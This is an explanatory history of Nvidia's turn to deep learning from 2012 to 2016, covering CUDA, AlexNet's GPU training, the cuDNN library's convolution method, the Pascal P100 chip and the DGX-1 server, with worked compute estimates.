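# Nvidia's turn to deep learning, 2012 to 2016

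## To 2012: graphics chips, CUDA and AlexNet

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. It first developed them to draw the images in video games. Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded the company in 1993, when, according to Fortune (2017), artificial intelligence was far from Huang's mind. Huang was chief executive until November 2026, when Nvidia announced his resignation. The company's turn to AI began in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network they had trained on two Nvidia gaming cards. Over the next four years, Nvidia built software, chips and eventually a complete computer for training such networks.

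A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. To train a network, a researcher feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, works backwards from the last layer to find how much each weight contributed to it (a procedure called backpropagation), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. Training takes a great many rounds, and nearly all the work in each round is multiplication and addition.

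### Why graphics chips suit the work

A central processing unit (CPU) works through its instructions largely in order. Much of its silicon is used for caching, which keeps recently used data close at hand, and for control, which determines what happens next. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) explained in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that GPU designers devote many more transistors to arithmetic and fewer to caching and control. The Nvidia GTX 280 card they used had 240 cores and could manage thousands of threads, which are running copies of a small program. A GPU is fast only when a job can be split into many similar pieces.

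Drawing a picture can be split that way because different cores can draw different areas of the screen. Training a network can be split that way too. In image recognition, most of the computing is convolution, the operation that slides small filters over an image. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton on the winning network, describes a layer with 384 filters, each a block of 3 × 3 × 256 weights. The layer produces 64,896 numbers. Each takes 2,304 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole layer needs about 150 million of each for a single image. None of the 64,896 numbers depends on any of the others, so a GPU can compute them in parallel.

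Until 2007, anyone who wanted to use a GPU for something other than graphics had to translate the problem into drawing operations (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010). CUDA, the software platform that Nvidia announced in 2006, replaced this with a language much like C, which most programmers already knew. The programmer writes a GPU kernel, a small program that many threads run in parallel across the chip. Each thread has its own index number, which determines the data it works on. Threads come in blocks, and the threads in one block share a small, very fast memory (16 kilobytes on the GTX 280). All threads can also reach the card's main memory, which is far larger and slower.

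Getting good results still took skill. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds on their card, and that the arithmetic accounted for only 0.5% of that time. The rest went on moving numbers between the computer's memory and the card's. They reduced these transfers by keeping all the weights on the card throughout training and bringing in examples in large batches. This works well, but the card's memory then limits the size of the network.

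### CUDA's first years

According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Huang hoped scientists would use GPUs for heavy computing such as weather simulation or oil exploration. He was not thinking of neural networks. He argued that CUDA's existence would expand the supercomputing market, but few agreed. A *Book review* of *The Thinking Machine*, the journalist Stephen Witt's history of Nvidia, notes that the market for such chips was tiny and that most experts thought parallel software was too hard to get working.

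Investors disliked the cost of CUDA. In a New Yorker article quoted by Understanding AI, Witt reported that Wall Street reacted "with dismay". The podcaster Ben Gilbert told Witt that Nvidia was spending many billions on an obscure part of academic and scientific computing, a market worth less than the money going into it. By the end of 2008 the share price had fallen 70%, though the financial crisis that year was probably part of the reason. The crisis does less to explain why CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Board members worried that the low share price would attract corporate raiders.

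Meanwhile, some neural network researchers had found CUDA useful for their work. In 2009 the group of Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had championed neural networks for decades, used it to train a network to recognize speech, and the quality of the results surprised him. Hinton told Witt that he then wrote to Nvidia to ask for a free card, saying he had just advised a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy the company's cards, but Nvidia refused.

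### Networks on GPUs before AlexNet

Other groups besides Hinton's trained neural networks on GPUs, some of them before the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet. Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* lists convolutional networks from 2006, 2009, 2010 and 2011.

In 2009, Raina and colleagues at Stanford measured GPU speedups for another type of network. Their GTX 280 was about 13 times faster than a dual-core CPU running well-optimized code when training a small model, and 73 times faster when training the largest, which had 45 million weights. Training the largest model on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on the CPU. They could also train a four-layer network with 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks. The comparable networks they found in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million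 weights.

In Switzerland, Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card in 2010 to train a plain network on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They used a bigger network, many distorted copies of the digits and a GPU that ran the training routines 40 times faster, but no new algorithm. Their error rate of 0.35% was the lowest published. A year later, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported speedups of 10 to 60 times over a CPU version for convolutional networks. For a large network, one pass through the training images took 35 minutes on the GPU and more than 35 hours on the CPU. Moving the program from a GTX 285 to the newer GTX 480 alone made it two to three times faster.

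Speedups like these depend a good deal on the CPU program used for comparison. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* gives the GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet, a peak of about 1.6 TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second), against about 0.2 for a quad-core CPU of the time. The card could also read its memory nearly ten times as fast. A sixty-fold speedup is therefore probably due partly to inefficient CPU code, and Understanding AI's claim that GPUs trained AlexNet "hundreds of times faster" than a CPU could looks too high. Even a ten- or twenty-fold speedup, though, cuts training time from months to days.

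The Swiss group's network won four image-recognition contests in 2011. But the historian Hsu (2025) points out in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that the datasets were small and the results did not change the field of computer vision.

### ImageNet

The large dataset, ImageNet, came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later at Stanford. Colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day could make use of so many pictures. Li's team collected photographs from the web and at first planned to have Princeton undergraduates check and label them, which the team estimated would take more than 18 years. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, did the work in two years, with three people looking at each image. ImageNet came out in 2009 with some 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

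From 2010 Li ran a yearly contest on a smaller portion of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Programs were usually scored by their top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Support vector machines, an older and mathematically tidier method, won in both 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. Li started to wonder whether the critics had been right.

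### How AlexNet worked

Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's students, believed that neural networks would keep getting better with more data. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky was very good at making code run fast on GPUs and had already written CUDA code for convolutional networks. He extended it to run on more than one GPU and trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

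AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers: five convolutional layers, then three in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Training took roughly 90 passes through the 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little to train the network on one card. The weights alone took up only about 240 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, but training also had to store working values for every weight and the outputs of every layer for a batch of 128 images.

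Krizhevsky and colleagues put half the filters on each card. The cards could read and write each other's memory directly, without going through the computer's main memory, but constant traffic would still have slowed the arithmetic, so the researchers let the cards communicate only at certain layers. Filters in the third layer took input from both cards, while those in the second, fourth and fifth took input only from their own. The last three layers drew on both. Choosing which layers to connect let the researchers keep communication to an acceptable fraction of the computing time. Compared with a one-card network that had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, the split version had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower and trained slightly faster. The split also led the first-layer filters on one card to respond mainly to color in every run, while those on the other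 largely ignored it.

It is possible to check how hard the cards were working. Counting multiplications and additions separately, one forward pass through the network takes about 1.43 billion operations. Training costs about three times as much, because, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the backward pass takes twice the work of the forward pass. For 1.2 million images and 90 passes that gives

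$$1.43 \times 10^{9} \times 3 \times 1.2 \times 10^{6} \times 90 \approx 4.6 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations.}$$

Two cards with a peak of 1.58 TFLOPS each, running for 5.5 days of 86,400 seconds, could have done at most

$$2 \times 1.58 \times 10^{12} \times 5.5 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{18}.$$

The training run thus used roughly 30% of the chips' theoretical peak. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* instead assumed, from experience, that GPUs run at 33% of their peak, and from that estimated about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The two estimates agree well and show that even Krizhevsky's code left room for faster software. Nvidia offered such software in 2014 with cuDNN, its library of ready-made GPU routines for neural networks.

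A quad-core CPU running at the same 30% of peak would have needed about three months for one training run. This mattered because Krizhevsky spent about a year repeatedly adjusting and retraining AlexNet. Two gaming cards running continuously could complete some sixty full runs a year, compared with about four on the CPU.

### The result, and where it came from

In the 2012 contest the Toronto entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. According to section 6 of the paper, the winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, and an average of five had 16.4%. The runner-up had also averaged several classifiers, so one network beat a combined entry by eight points. The count of 4.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations covers only that one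 network, and all seven together took a good deal more.

Hsu thinks that neural networks, large datasets and GPUs depended on one another, and the years before 2012 support this fairly well. The Swiss group had fast GPU code but small datasets, and few people in computer vision took notice. The contestants of 2010 and 2011 had ImageNet but used older methods, and progress nearly stopped. Yann LeCun, who had studied with Hinton, described a network broadly similar in design to AlexNet in 1998. It had 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet, and he had neither the chips nor the pictures to train a much larger one.

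The Toronto team also chose methods whose effects are hard to separate from those of the hardware. Its units used a very simple function, max(0, *x*), instead of the usual S-shaped curve. On a small test network, this cut the number of training steps needed to reach a given error by a factor of six, nearly as large as the gap in peak speed between a GTX 580 and a CPU. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the usual function. Dropout, a technique that switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each step, kept the network from memorizing its training images but roughly doubled the number of steps. Shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs also reduced memorization, and without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network. Cireşan and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that progress in hardware might matter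 more than progress in algorithms, and later researchers tried to measure whether it did. AlexNet alone cannot settle the question, since nobody ran the same network without the fast chips or without the new methods.

Krizhevsky presented the work in Florence in October 2012. Many veterans of computer vision remained unconvinced, though LeCun, who was in the audience, called it a turning point. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" said that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory of current GPUs and by how long the researchers were willing to wait. It reported that results had improved whenever they made the network larger and trained it longer, and predicted further gains "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available."

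## 2013 and 2014: Nvidia's decision and the cuDNN library

AlexNet ran on two GPUs in one computer, while Google's network, the largest of 2012, ran on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores and no GPUs. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described DistBelief, the software that spread the training across those machines. The network had more than a billion weights and was trained in a few days on ten million stills from YouTube. Although nobody had labeled the pictures, some units came to respond to faces and others to cats.

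A year later, a Stanford group led by Andrew Ng, who had also worked on DistBelief, got much the same result with three machines. The group put four GTX 680 gaming cards in each machine, 12 GPUs in all, and trained a network of similar size in a couple of days (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). Bryan Catanzaro, one of the paper's authors, worked at Nvidia.

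### Twelve GPUs and a thousand machines

The main difficulty was moving data between the machines. If each GPU kept a full copy of the network and processed its own share of the pictures, the copies would have to exchange their corrections to the weights regularly. A network of 250 million weights takes up 1 gigabyte. The Stanford code could calculate the corrections for one picture in milliseconds, but sending a gigabyte over ordinary Ethernet took at least 8 seconds, so the GPUs would have been idle most of the time. Each copy would also have had to fit on a single GPU.

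Coates and colleagues therefore split up the network itself. Each GPU handled one region of the picture and the units that took input from it. With four GPUs, each would take a 100 × 100 quarter of a 200 × 200 picture. A unit in the first layer covered only a 20 × 20 window, so each GPU needed little from its neighbors beyond a strip along the border. This was far less data, but the GPUs had to wait for it at every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass. AlexNet's two GPUs had exchanged data like this inside one computer. To do it between computers, the group used InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. It had delays of microseconds and carried up to 56 gigabits a second, enough to move a gigabyte in about a seventh of a second.

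The group also had to speed up the code on each card. Its first version of the main calculation ran at 0.3 TFLOPS on cards capable of more than 1 TFLOPS. The group then rearranged the network so that blocks of units took input from the same window. This turned the calculation into many ordinary matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 0.7 and 0.9 TFLOPS.

With 16 machines and 64 GPUs, the Stanford group could train a network of 11.2 billion weights in about three days. The best face-detecting unit in the group's smaller network, which had 1.8 billion weights, sorted faces from other pictures with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the best unit in the larger network. For cats the figures were 73.0% and 69.4%, where guessing would have given 64.7%. The AlexNet team had predicted further gains from faster GPUs and bigger datasets, but six times as many weights brought no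 gain here, at least for a network learning from unlabeled pictures. The Stanford group thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

Nvidia emphasized the hardware comparison more. In an early 2016 blog post, *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, Huang wrote that 12 Nvidia GPUs "could deliver the deep-learning performance of 2,000 CPUs." The figure of 2,000 is right if each CPU had eight cores. In a talk that Tom's Hardware covered in *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain*, Huang also compared three GPU servers with Google's thousand servers and likened a network with a billion connections to a honeybee's brain.

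Twelve cards at 0.8 TFLOPS each come to about 10 TFLOPS, while Google's 16,000 cores had a peak of some 800 TFLOPS, at about 0.2 TFLOPS per quad-core CPU. The cluster would still have been well ahead if its cores were several times slower, so the slogan doesn't mean that one GPU could do the arithmetic of 167 CPUs. Coordination probably wasted much of the cluster's capacity. Dean and colleagues found that 81 machines trained their network of 1.7 billion weights only a little over 12 times as fast as one machine. InfiniBand and careful code probably account for a good part of the Stanford result.

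But Dean and colleagues also trained a speech-recognition network of 42 million weights on their CPU cluster in less than a tenth of the time a GPU took to reach the same accuracy. In the fastest version, 200 copies of the network trained on different parts of the data. Each copy sent its corrections to a central store of weights, called a parameter server, and continued without waiting for the others. The copies therefore usually worked from slightly outdated weights, but this did little harm.

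But this compared a whole cluster with one GPU, and the stated aim was the best accuracy in the shortest time "regardless of resource requirements". The result is therefore weak evidence about which chip gave more for the money. It does show that in 2012 a company with thousands of spare machines could get some results sooner without Nvidia. The Google team also objected that GPUs had too little memory, typically under 6 gigabytes, but the Stanford group largely got around that by splitting the network across cards. By 2017, when a blogger published the review *Google DistBelief paper*, other systems had long overtaken DistBelief, and most of them could train across many GPUs.

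### When Huang decided

According to Wired, the Stanford project began at a breakfast where Nvidia's Bill Dally heard about Google's cat-recognizing network, which ran on thousands of CPUs. Dally bet that a few GPUs could do the job and asked Catanzaro to prove it. Catanzaro has insisted that Nvidia's work on AI did not start there, since he had been working on GPUs for AI as a graduate student at Berkeley. He joined Nvidia's research group after finishing his doctorate in 2011. In the interview *Working AI*, he recalled that the Stanford paper drew a lot of attention at Nvidia and that the company then turned a small library he had been writing into cuDNN.

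Stephen Witt tells a more dramatic story in an extract from *The Thinking Machine* published by Air Mail. Early in 2013 Catanzaro showed his prototype to Nvidia's software team, who panned it, so he took it to Huang. Huang knew little about neural networks, but he cleared his schedule, spent a weekend reading, and at their next meeting seemed to know at least as much as Catanzaro. By mid-2013 he was calling the library the most important project in Nvidia's 20-year history. He had written OIALO on his whiteboard, for "once in a lifetime opportunity". Greg Estes, a vice-president, told Witt that an e-mail one Friday evening announced that Nvidia was no longer a graphics company, and that "by Monday morning, we were an AI company".

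Other accounts give other dates:

- Nusca (2017), in *This Man Is Leading an AI Revolution in Silicon Valley*, wrote that Huang saw the future of computing "more than a decade ago", so before 2007.
- A Fortune feature from 2016 had Nvidia starting its "massive bet" on deep learning about five years earlier, around 2011.
- Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia* (2023), a podcast episode by one of the company's first investors, has university laboratories approaching Nvidia just before AlexNet and goes straight on to the decision. Mark Stevens, a Nvidia board member since 1993, spoke in it of a market worth nothing in "2012, 2014, 15".
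- Huang told Fortune (2016) in March of that year that AI had plodded along for 50 years and "all of a sudden last year something happened."

Some of these dates refer to different events. The one before 2007 fits only CUDA. His remark about "last year" answered a question about adoption, so he was probably talking about customers. His 2016 blog post also places the Stanford work after 2011 and before AlexNet. That is too early for the published experiments, because they repeated a 2012 Google result and the paper cites AlexNet.

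Nvidia most likely made the decision in 2013. The Stanford paper appeared that year and cuDNN the year after. Nvidia's *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution* says that Pascal, the chip design the company launched in 2016, took three years to develop, which also points to about 2013. But the evidence for what Huang thought and said that year comes mostly from interviews Witt did a decade later, when everyone involved knew how well things had turned out.

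Estes may well have received such an e-mail, but it is harder to believe that the company changed in a single weekend. cuDNN came out in September 2014, more than a year after Huang had called it his most important project, and by then Catanzaro had left for the Chinese internet company Baidu. Huang described a slower change in his account to Sequoia Capital. He said Nvidia added people and costs, had to learn new skills, and sought out AI researchers, while he emphasized each small success as much as he could to keep the staff behind the plan.

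Witt writes that Huang announced he was "betting the company". The description seems partly justified. Huang called the change "a giant pivot" that drew attention away from the gaming business, and Ng was impressed by how quickly Huang moved resources to it. There were also few customers at the time. In his 2016 post, Huang wrote that over 3,400 companies were working with Nvidia on deep learning, nearly 35 times as many as two years before, which means there were only about 100 around the start of 2014.

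Still, the phrase exaggerates the danger. Nvidia really had bet the company in the mid-1990s, when a customer returned almost all of the 250,000 units it had bought of Nvidia's first chip, and Nvidia had money for only one more attempt. In *The Nvidia Way*, Kim describes Huang reading out the bank balance to the staff in the cafeteria. In 2013 Nvidia was a successful public company with billions of dollars in sales. If deep learning had failed, people would have kept buying its cards for games, the same cards the Stanford group had used. CUDA already existed, and cuDNN must have cost very little compared with a new chip. Pascal cost $2 billion, but Nvidia sold that design to gamers too. Spending on CUDA for years, with hardly any market in sight, looks like the riskier decision. Huang himself has played down the break, saying in Weights & Biases' *Jensen Huang* that Nvidia was "always in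 the field of accelerated computing."

### How cuDNN works

Frameworks such as Caffe, Theano and Torch let researchers define a network without programming a GPU, but somebody had to write each framework's own GPU kernels for convolution and other basic steps. A kernel's speed depends on details of the chip, such as how much on-chip memory it has, so the kernels needed retuning whenever Nvidia changed the design. Kernels could also stop being fast when the networks changed. Krizhevsky had sped up his early kernels by keeping the filters in cache memory, but the Stanford group could not, because one of their filters could be larger than the whole cache.

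Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *cuDNN* that scientific computing had long ago solved the problem of re-optimizing code for each new processor. Its solution was BLAS, a standard set of matrix routines that programmers call by name and specialists rewrite to run fast on each new processor. cuDNN was meant to do the same for neural networks. Most of its routines are straightforward to write, but convolution is hard.

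A convolution can be computed as one matrix multiplication. For example, a 3 × 3 picture might have three channels, with two filters that each cover 2 × 2 points in every channel. Each filter fits on the picture in four positions. In each position it covers 12 numbers, and the output is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by the matching weight in the filter. Writing each filter as a row of 12 weights gives a 2 × 12 matrix, and writing the 12 numbers under each position as a column gives a 12 × 4 matrix. Multiplying the first matrix by the second produces all eight outputs.

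In general, with *N* pictures of *C* channels, *K* filters of *R* × *S* points and an output of *P* × *Q* positions, the sizes are

$$(K \times CRS) \cdot (CRS \times NPQ) = (K \times NPQ).$$

This is attractive because Nvidia already had a very fast routine for multiplying matrices. In a large multiplication, the chip uses each number many times after fetching it, so it spends its time on arithmetic instead of waiting for memory. The method also works well for layers of different shapes. Early layers tend to have few channels and large filters, and later ones many channels and small filters, but the product *CRS* is usually large in both.

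The drawback is the copying. Neighboring positions overlap, so the same number appears in several columns. In the small example 27 numbers become 48. One of the layers that Chetlur and colleagues used for testing has a batch of 128 pictures with 96 channels of 64 × 64 points, and filters of 9 × 9, which fit in 56 × 56 positions. At 4 bytes per number, the input takes up

$$128 \times 96 \times 64 \times 64 \times 4 \approx 0.2 \text{ GB},$$

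and the matrix made from it takes up

$$(96 \times 9 \times 9) \times (128 \times 56 \times 56) \times 4 \approx 12.5 \text{ GB}.$$

That is 62 times as much, and roughly the whole memory of a Tesla K40, the data-center card used in the tests. Some programs avoided this by building the matrix for one picture at a time, which takes about 0.1 GB in this case. But the multiplications may then be too small to keep the GPU busy, and the GPU still has to write all the copies to the card's main memory and read them back.

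cuDNN never stores the big matrix at all. Nvidia's multiplication routine already worked in tiles: it loaded a small block of each matrix into on-chip memory and multiplied the blocks while fetching the next ones. When cuDNN needs a tile of the copied matrix, it works out which numbers of the original input belong there and loads them straight into on-chip memory. The copies exist only there, and only for as long as the chip needs them.

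Finding the right numbers takes extra arithmetic. Suppose the routine needs the number at row 5,000, column 100,000 of the 12.5 GB matrix, counting from zero. If the rows run channel by channel, 81 to a channel, then row 5,000 belongs to channel 61 and to row 6, column 5 of the filter. If the columns run picture by picture, 3,136 to a picture, then column 100,000 belongs to picture 31, with the filter placed at row 49, column 40. The number is at row 55, column 45 of channel 61 in picture 31. GPUs are slow at division, so cuDNN replaces the divisions with multiplications and shifts.

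The team considered two other methods. Fast Fourier transforms reduce the amount of arithmetic, but they need a lot of temporary memory and work badly when filters move more than one point at a time. Calculating convolutions directly can be very fast, but it needs many specialized versions for different layer sizes. Krizhevsky's newer library, cuda-convnet2, used this method and slowed down badly with batches of 64 images or fewer.

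### Results and adoption

On the K40, cuDNN ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet2. Its advantage was greatest with small batches, and it kept 86% of its top speed even with 16 pictures at a time. It ran at 1.0 to 1.41 times the speed of Caffe's own convolution code.

Chetlur and colleagues also ran the library on a GTX 980, a gaming card with Nvidia's next chip design. The table gives the speed for each test layer in TFLOPS, with the share of the card's peak in parentheses.

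| Layer | Filter size | Tesla K40 | GTX 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 × 11 | 0.99 (23%) | 1.46 (30%) |
| 2 | 9 × 9 | 1.52 (35%) | 2.49 (51%) |
| 3 | 9 × 9 | 1.51 (35%) | 2.42 (49%) |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 1.38 (32%) | 2.19 (45%) |
| 5 | 3 × 3 | 1.01 (24%) | 1.87 (38%) |

The GTX 980's peak speed was only 15% higher than the K40's, but the layers ran about 1.5 to 1.85 times as fast on it, and users did not have to change their code. Layer 2, which has the 12.5 GB matrix, takes about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per batch, or half a second on the K40 and a third of a second on the GTX 980.

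The percentages on the K40 are modest, similar to the roughly 30% that AlexNet's training run reached on a different chip design. But AlexNet's result depended on Krizhevsky's skill, and with cuDNN a researcher who had never written a GPU kernel could get about the same percentage.

In Caffe, a framework from Berkeley, cuDNN made training 1.36 times as fast on the framework's own version of AlexNet. The forward pass gained more than the backward pass (1.45 against 1.30 times), and updating the weights gained nothing. All of these measurements come from the people who wrote the library or adopted it, and the gain is small compared with the ten-fold or greater speedups that researchers had reported when they first moved from CPUs to GPUs. But users only had to set one option when installing Caffe, and their networks ran as before. Caffe used its own routines where cuDNN lacked them.

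Baidu added cuDNN to PADDLE, its internal framework, and measured an average performance gain of 30% over code that built the copied matrix in full. The library also used less memory, which let Baidu's researchers train larger models with larger batches. They used cuDNN for speech and language as well as images.

BigDATAwire reported in August 2015 that version 3 of cuDNN would work with four popular frameworks without further setup. Chetlur and colleagues had noted that other companies could write the same routines for their own processors, as they had done with BLAS. Nvidia's version ran only on Nvidia GPUs.

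## 2015 and 2016: Pascal, the DGX-1 and the first AI revenue

In March 2015, six months after cuDNN came out, Huang opened Nvidia's annual developer conference with four announcements and added the words "and Deep Learning" to each. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's GTC 2015 Keynote* (2015) lists a new GPU, "a very fast box", the plan for future chips, and self-driving cars. The GPU was a $999 gaming card, the GTX Titan X. Huang said it could train AlexNet in three and a half days, compared with about a week on the original Titan and 43 days on a 16-core CPU. The box held four Titan X cards and cost $15,000. Nvidia called it the DIGITS DevBox, after DIGITS, its program for setting up and training networks.

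The Titan X used Maxwell, Nvidia's chip design at the time. Huang said that systems built on the next design, Pascal, could be ten times as fast, though the small print on his slide read "Very rough estimates". He expected the gain to come from less exact arithmetic, memory stacked in layers, and NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Talks Titan X, Next-Gen Pascal, Deep Learning And Elon Musk* (2015) reports that he also promised up to 32 GB of memory.

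| | Forecast, March 2015 | Shipped in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory speed | about 750 GB/s | 732 GB/s |
| Memory size | up to 32 GB | 16 GB |
| GPUs joined by NVLink | up to 64 | 8, in the DGX-1 |
| Training speed | 10 times Maxwell | 12 times a four-GPU Maxwell system, by Nvidia's count |

The tenfold forecast was for whole systems, and Nvidia based its claim of a twelvefold gain on a system with eight GPUs. The gain on a single GPU was much smaller. Mujtaba (2016), in *NVIDIA's 5th Gen Flagship Pascal GPU is 70% Faster Than Maxwell*, reported a slide from the 2016 conference that listed Pascal as 70% faster than Maxwell when running cuDNN.

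### What changed in the P100

The P100 was the first Pascal chip for data centers. Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016) compares it with two older data-center cards, the K40 and the Maxwell-based M40. The speeds below are peak speeds at each card's highest clock rate.

| | K40 | M40 | P100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision (TFLOPS) | 5.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| Double precision (TFLOPS) | 1.7 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
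| Memory speed (GB/s) | 288 | 288 | 732 |
| Memory size (GB) | up to 12 | up to 24 | 16 |
| Transistors (billions) | 7.1 | 8.0 | 15.3 |

The single-precision figure follows from the number of cores. The P100 has 3,584 of them, running at up to 1.48 billion cycles a second, and each can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle:

$$3{,}584 \times 2 \times 1.48 \times 10^{9} \approx 10.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ operations per second.}$$

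The chip is twice as fast in half precision, at 21.2 TFLOPS. Two 16-bit numbers fit in the space of one 32-bit number, and new instructions let a core work on both at once. Half precision also halves the memory a network takes up and the data the GPU has to move.

Half precision is less accurate than single precision. Between 1 and 2, neighboring half-precision numbers are about 0.001 apart, so if a training step should raise a weight from 1 to 1.0001, the result rounds back to 1. Training consists largely of small corrections like this. A program can avoid the problem by multiplying in half precision and keeping the weights in single precision. Nvidia meant this sort of mixture by "mixed precision", though Tom's Hardware took the term to mean single and double. Nvidia argued that neural networks tolerate small errors better than other scientific programs do, because of the way backpropagation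 trains them.

The P100's memory was faster mainly because its connection to the GPU was wider. On earlier cards, separate memory chips sat around the GPU and exchanged 384 bits with it at a time. For the P100, Nvidia stacked memory chips four high, placed four of these stacks right beside the GPU in the same package, and connected them over a path 4,096 bits wide. Each line carried only about 1.4 gigabits a second, compared with 6 on the M40, but the P100 had more than ten times as many lines. Its total memory speed was two and a half times the M40's, which Nvidia rounded up to three.

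Memory speed determines how often the cores have to wait for data. To reach its single-precision peak, the M40 had to do about 95 operations for every number it fetched from memory, while the P100 had to do only about 58. Convolution with cuDNN can reach these ratios fairly easily. But a step like max(0, *x*) uses each number only once, so its speed depends almost entirely on the memory.

### Connecting the GPUs

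The simplest way to train on eight GPUs is the one the Stanford group had found too slow over Ethernet, with a full copy of the network on every GPU. The copies have to keep exchanging gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. AlexNet's 60 million gradients, one for each weight, come to 240 MB at 4 bytes each. At peak one-way speeds, sending them takes

$$\frac{240 \text{ MB}}{16 \text{ GB/s}} = 15 \text{ ms over PCIe}, \qquad \frac{240 \text{ MB}}{80 \text{ GB/s}} = 3 \text{ ms over NVLink.}$$

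Nvidia usually advertised NVLink at 160 GB/s, which counts both directions. The 80 GB/s in each direction is the combined speed of four 20 GB/s links on each P100. In the DGX-1 these links lead to four different GPUs, so sending all the gradients directly to one neighbor would use only one link and take 12 ms. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, keeps all four links busy by treating the eight GPUs as two interwoven rings and passing the data along in small pieces. Nvidia put the speed of such exchanges at more than 60 GB/s, compared with 10 GB/s over PCIe on older hardware.

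NVLink helps more when the GPUs spend less time calculating between exchanges of gradients. Nvidia trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 50 layers, on eight P100s connected by NVLink and on eight connected by PCIe. With 64 pictures per GPU in each batch, the NVLink system processed 1,513 pictures a second and the PCIe system 1,096, a gain of about 40%. With 8 pictures per GPU, the speeds were 863 and 531, a gain of just over 60%. The gradients are the same size in both cases, but with fewer pictures the GPUs do less arithmetic between exchanges.

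NVLink was five times as fast as PCIe and made training about one and a half times as fast. Nvidia's efficiency figures imply that a single P100 processed about 200 pictures a second, so with 64 pictures per GPU, eight GPUs did the work of about seven and a half over NVLink and about five and a half over PCIe.

### Not a chip for AI alone

Many scientific simulations need double precision, in which each number takes 64 bits, but neural networks hardly do. The M40 was very weak at it. Nvidia made double precision a key design goal for the P100 and gave the chip 1,792 units for it, which made it 25 times as fast as the M40 at such work. A good part of the P100's silicon therefore did little for training neural networks.

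Nvidia introduced units made only for neural networks, called Tensor Cores, in 2017 with Volta, its next design. Its Volta whitepaper describes them as multiplying 4 × 4 matrices in mixed precision. Each matrix multiplication replaces 64 separate multiplications and the accompanying additions.

### The DGX-1

Nvidia announced the DGX-1 on April 5, 2016. It cost $129,000 and had eight P100s, two Intel Xeon CPUs, 512 GB of system memory, about 7 terabytes of fast storage and four InfiniBand ports for connecting several machines. The computer drew up to 3,200 watts.

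Each GPU had only four links, so the GPUs could not all connect directly to one another. Nvidia arranged them like the corners of a cube, with a link along each of the 12 edges and across both diagonals of two opposite faces. This layout uses all 16 links and forms two groups of four, with each GPU linked directly to the other three in its group. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Unveils the DGX-1 HPC Server*, any two GPUs without a direct link are only one hop further apart.

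Software was a large part of the product. At launch Nvidia included CUDA, cuDNN, DIGITS and tuned versions of Caffe, Theano and Torch, and it later added TensorFlow and others. Frameworks often need different versions of the same library, so Nvidia put each framework in a container, which bundles a program with the software it depends on. One part of the GPU driver runs inside the container and another in the operating system, and the two have to match exactly, so Nvidia wrote a tool that adds the matching part when the container starts. Researchers could then switch frameworks without reinstalling anything.

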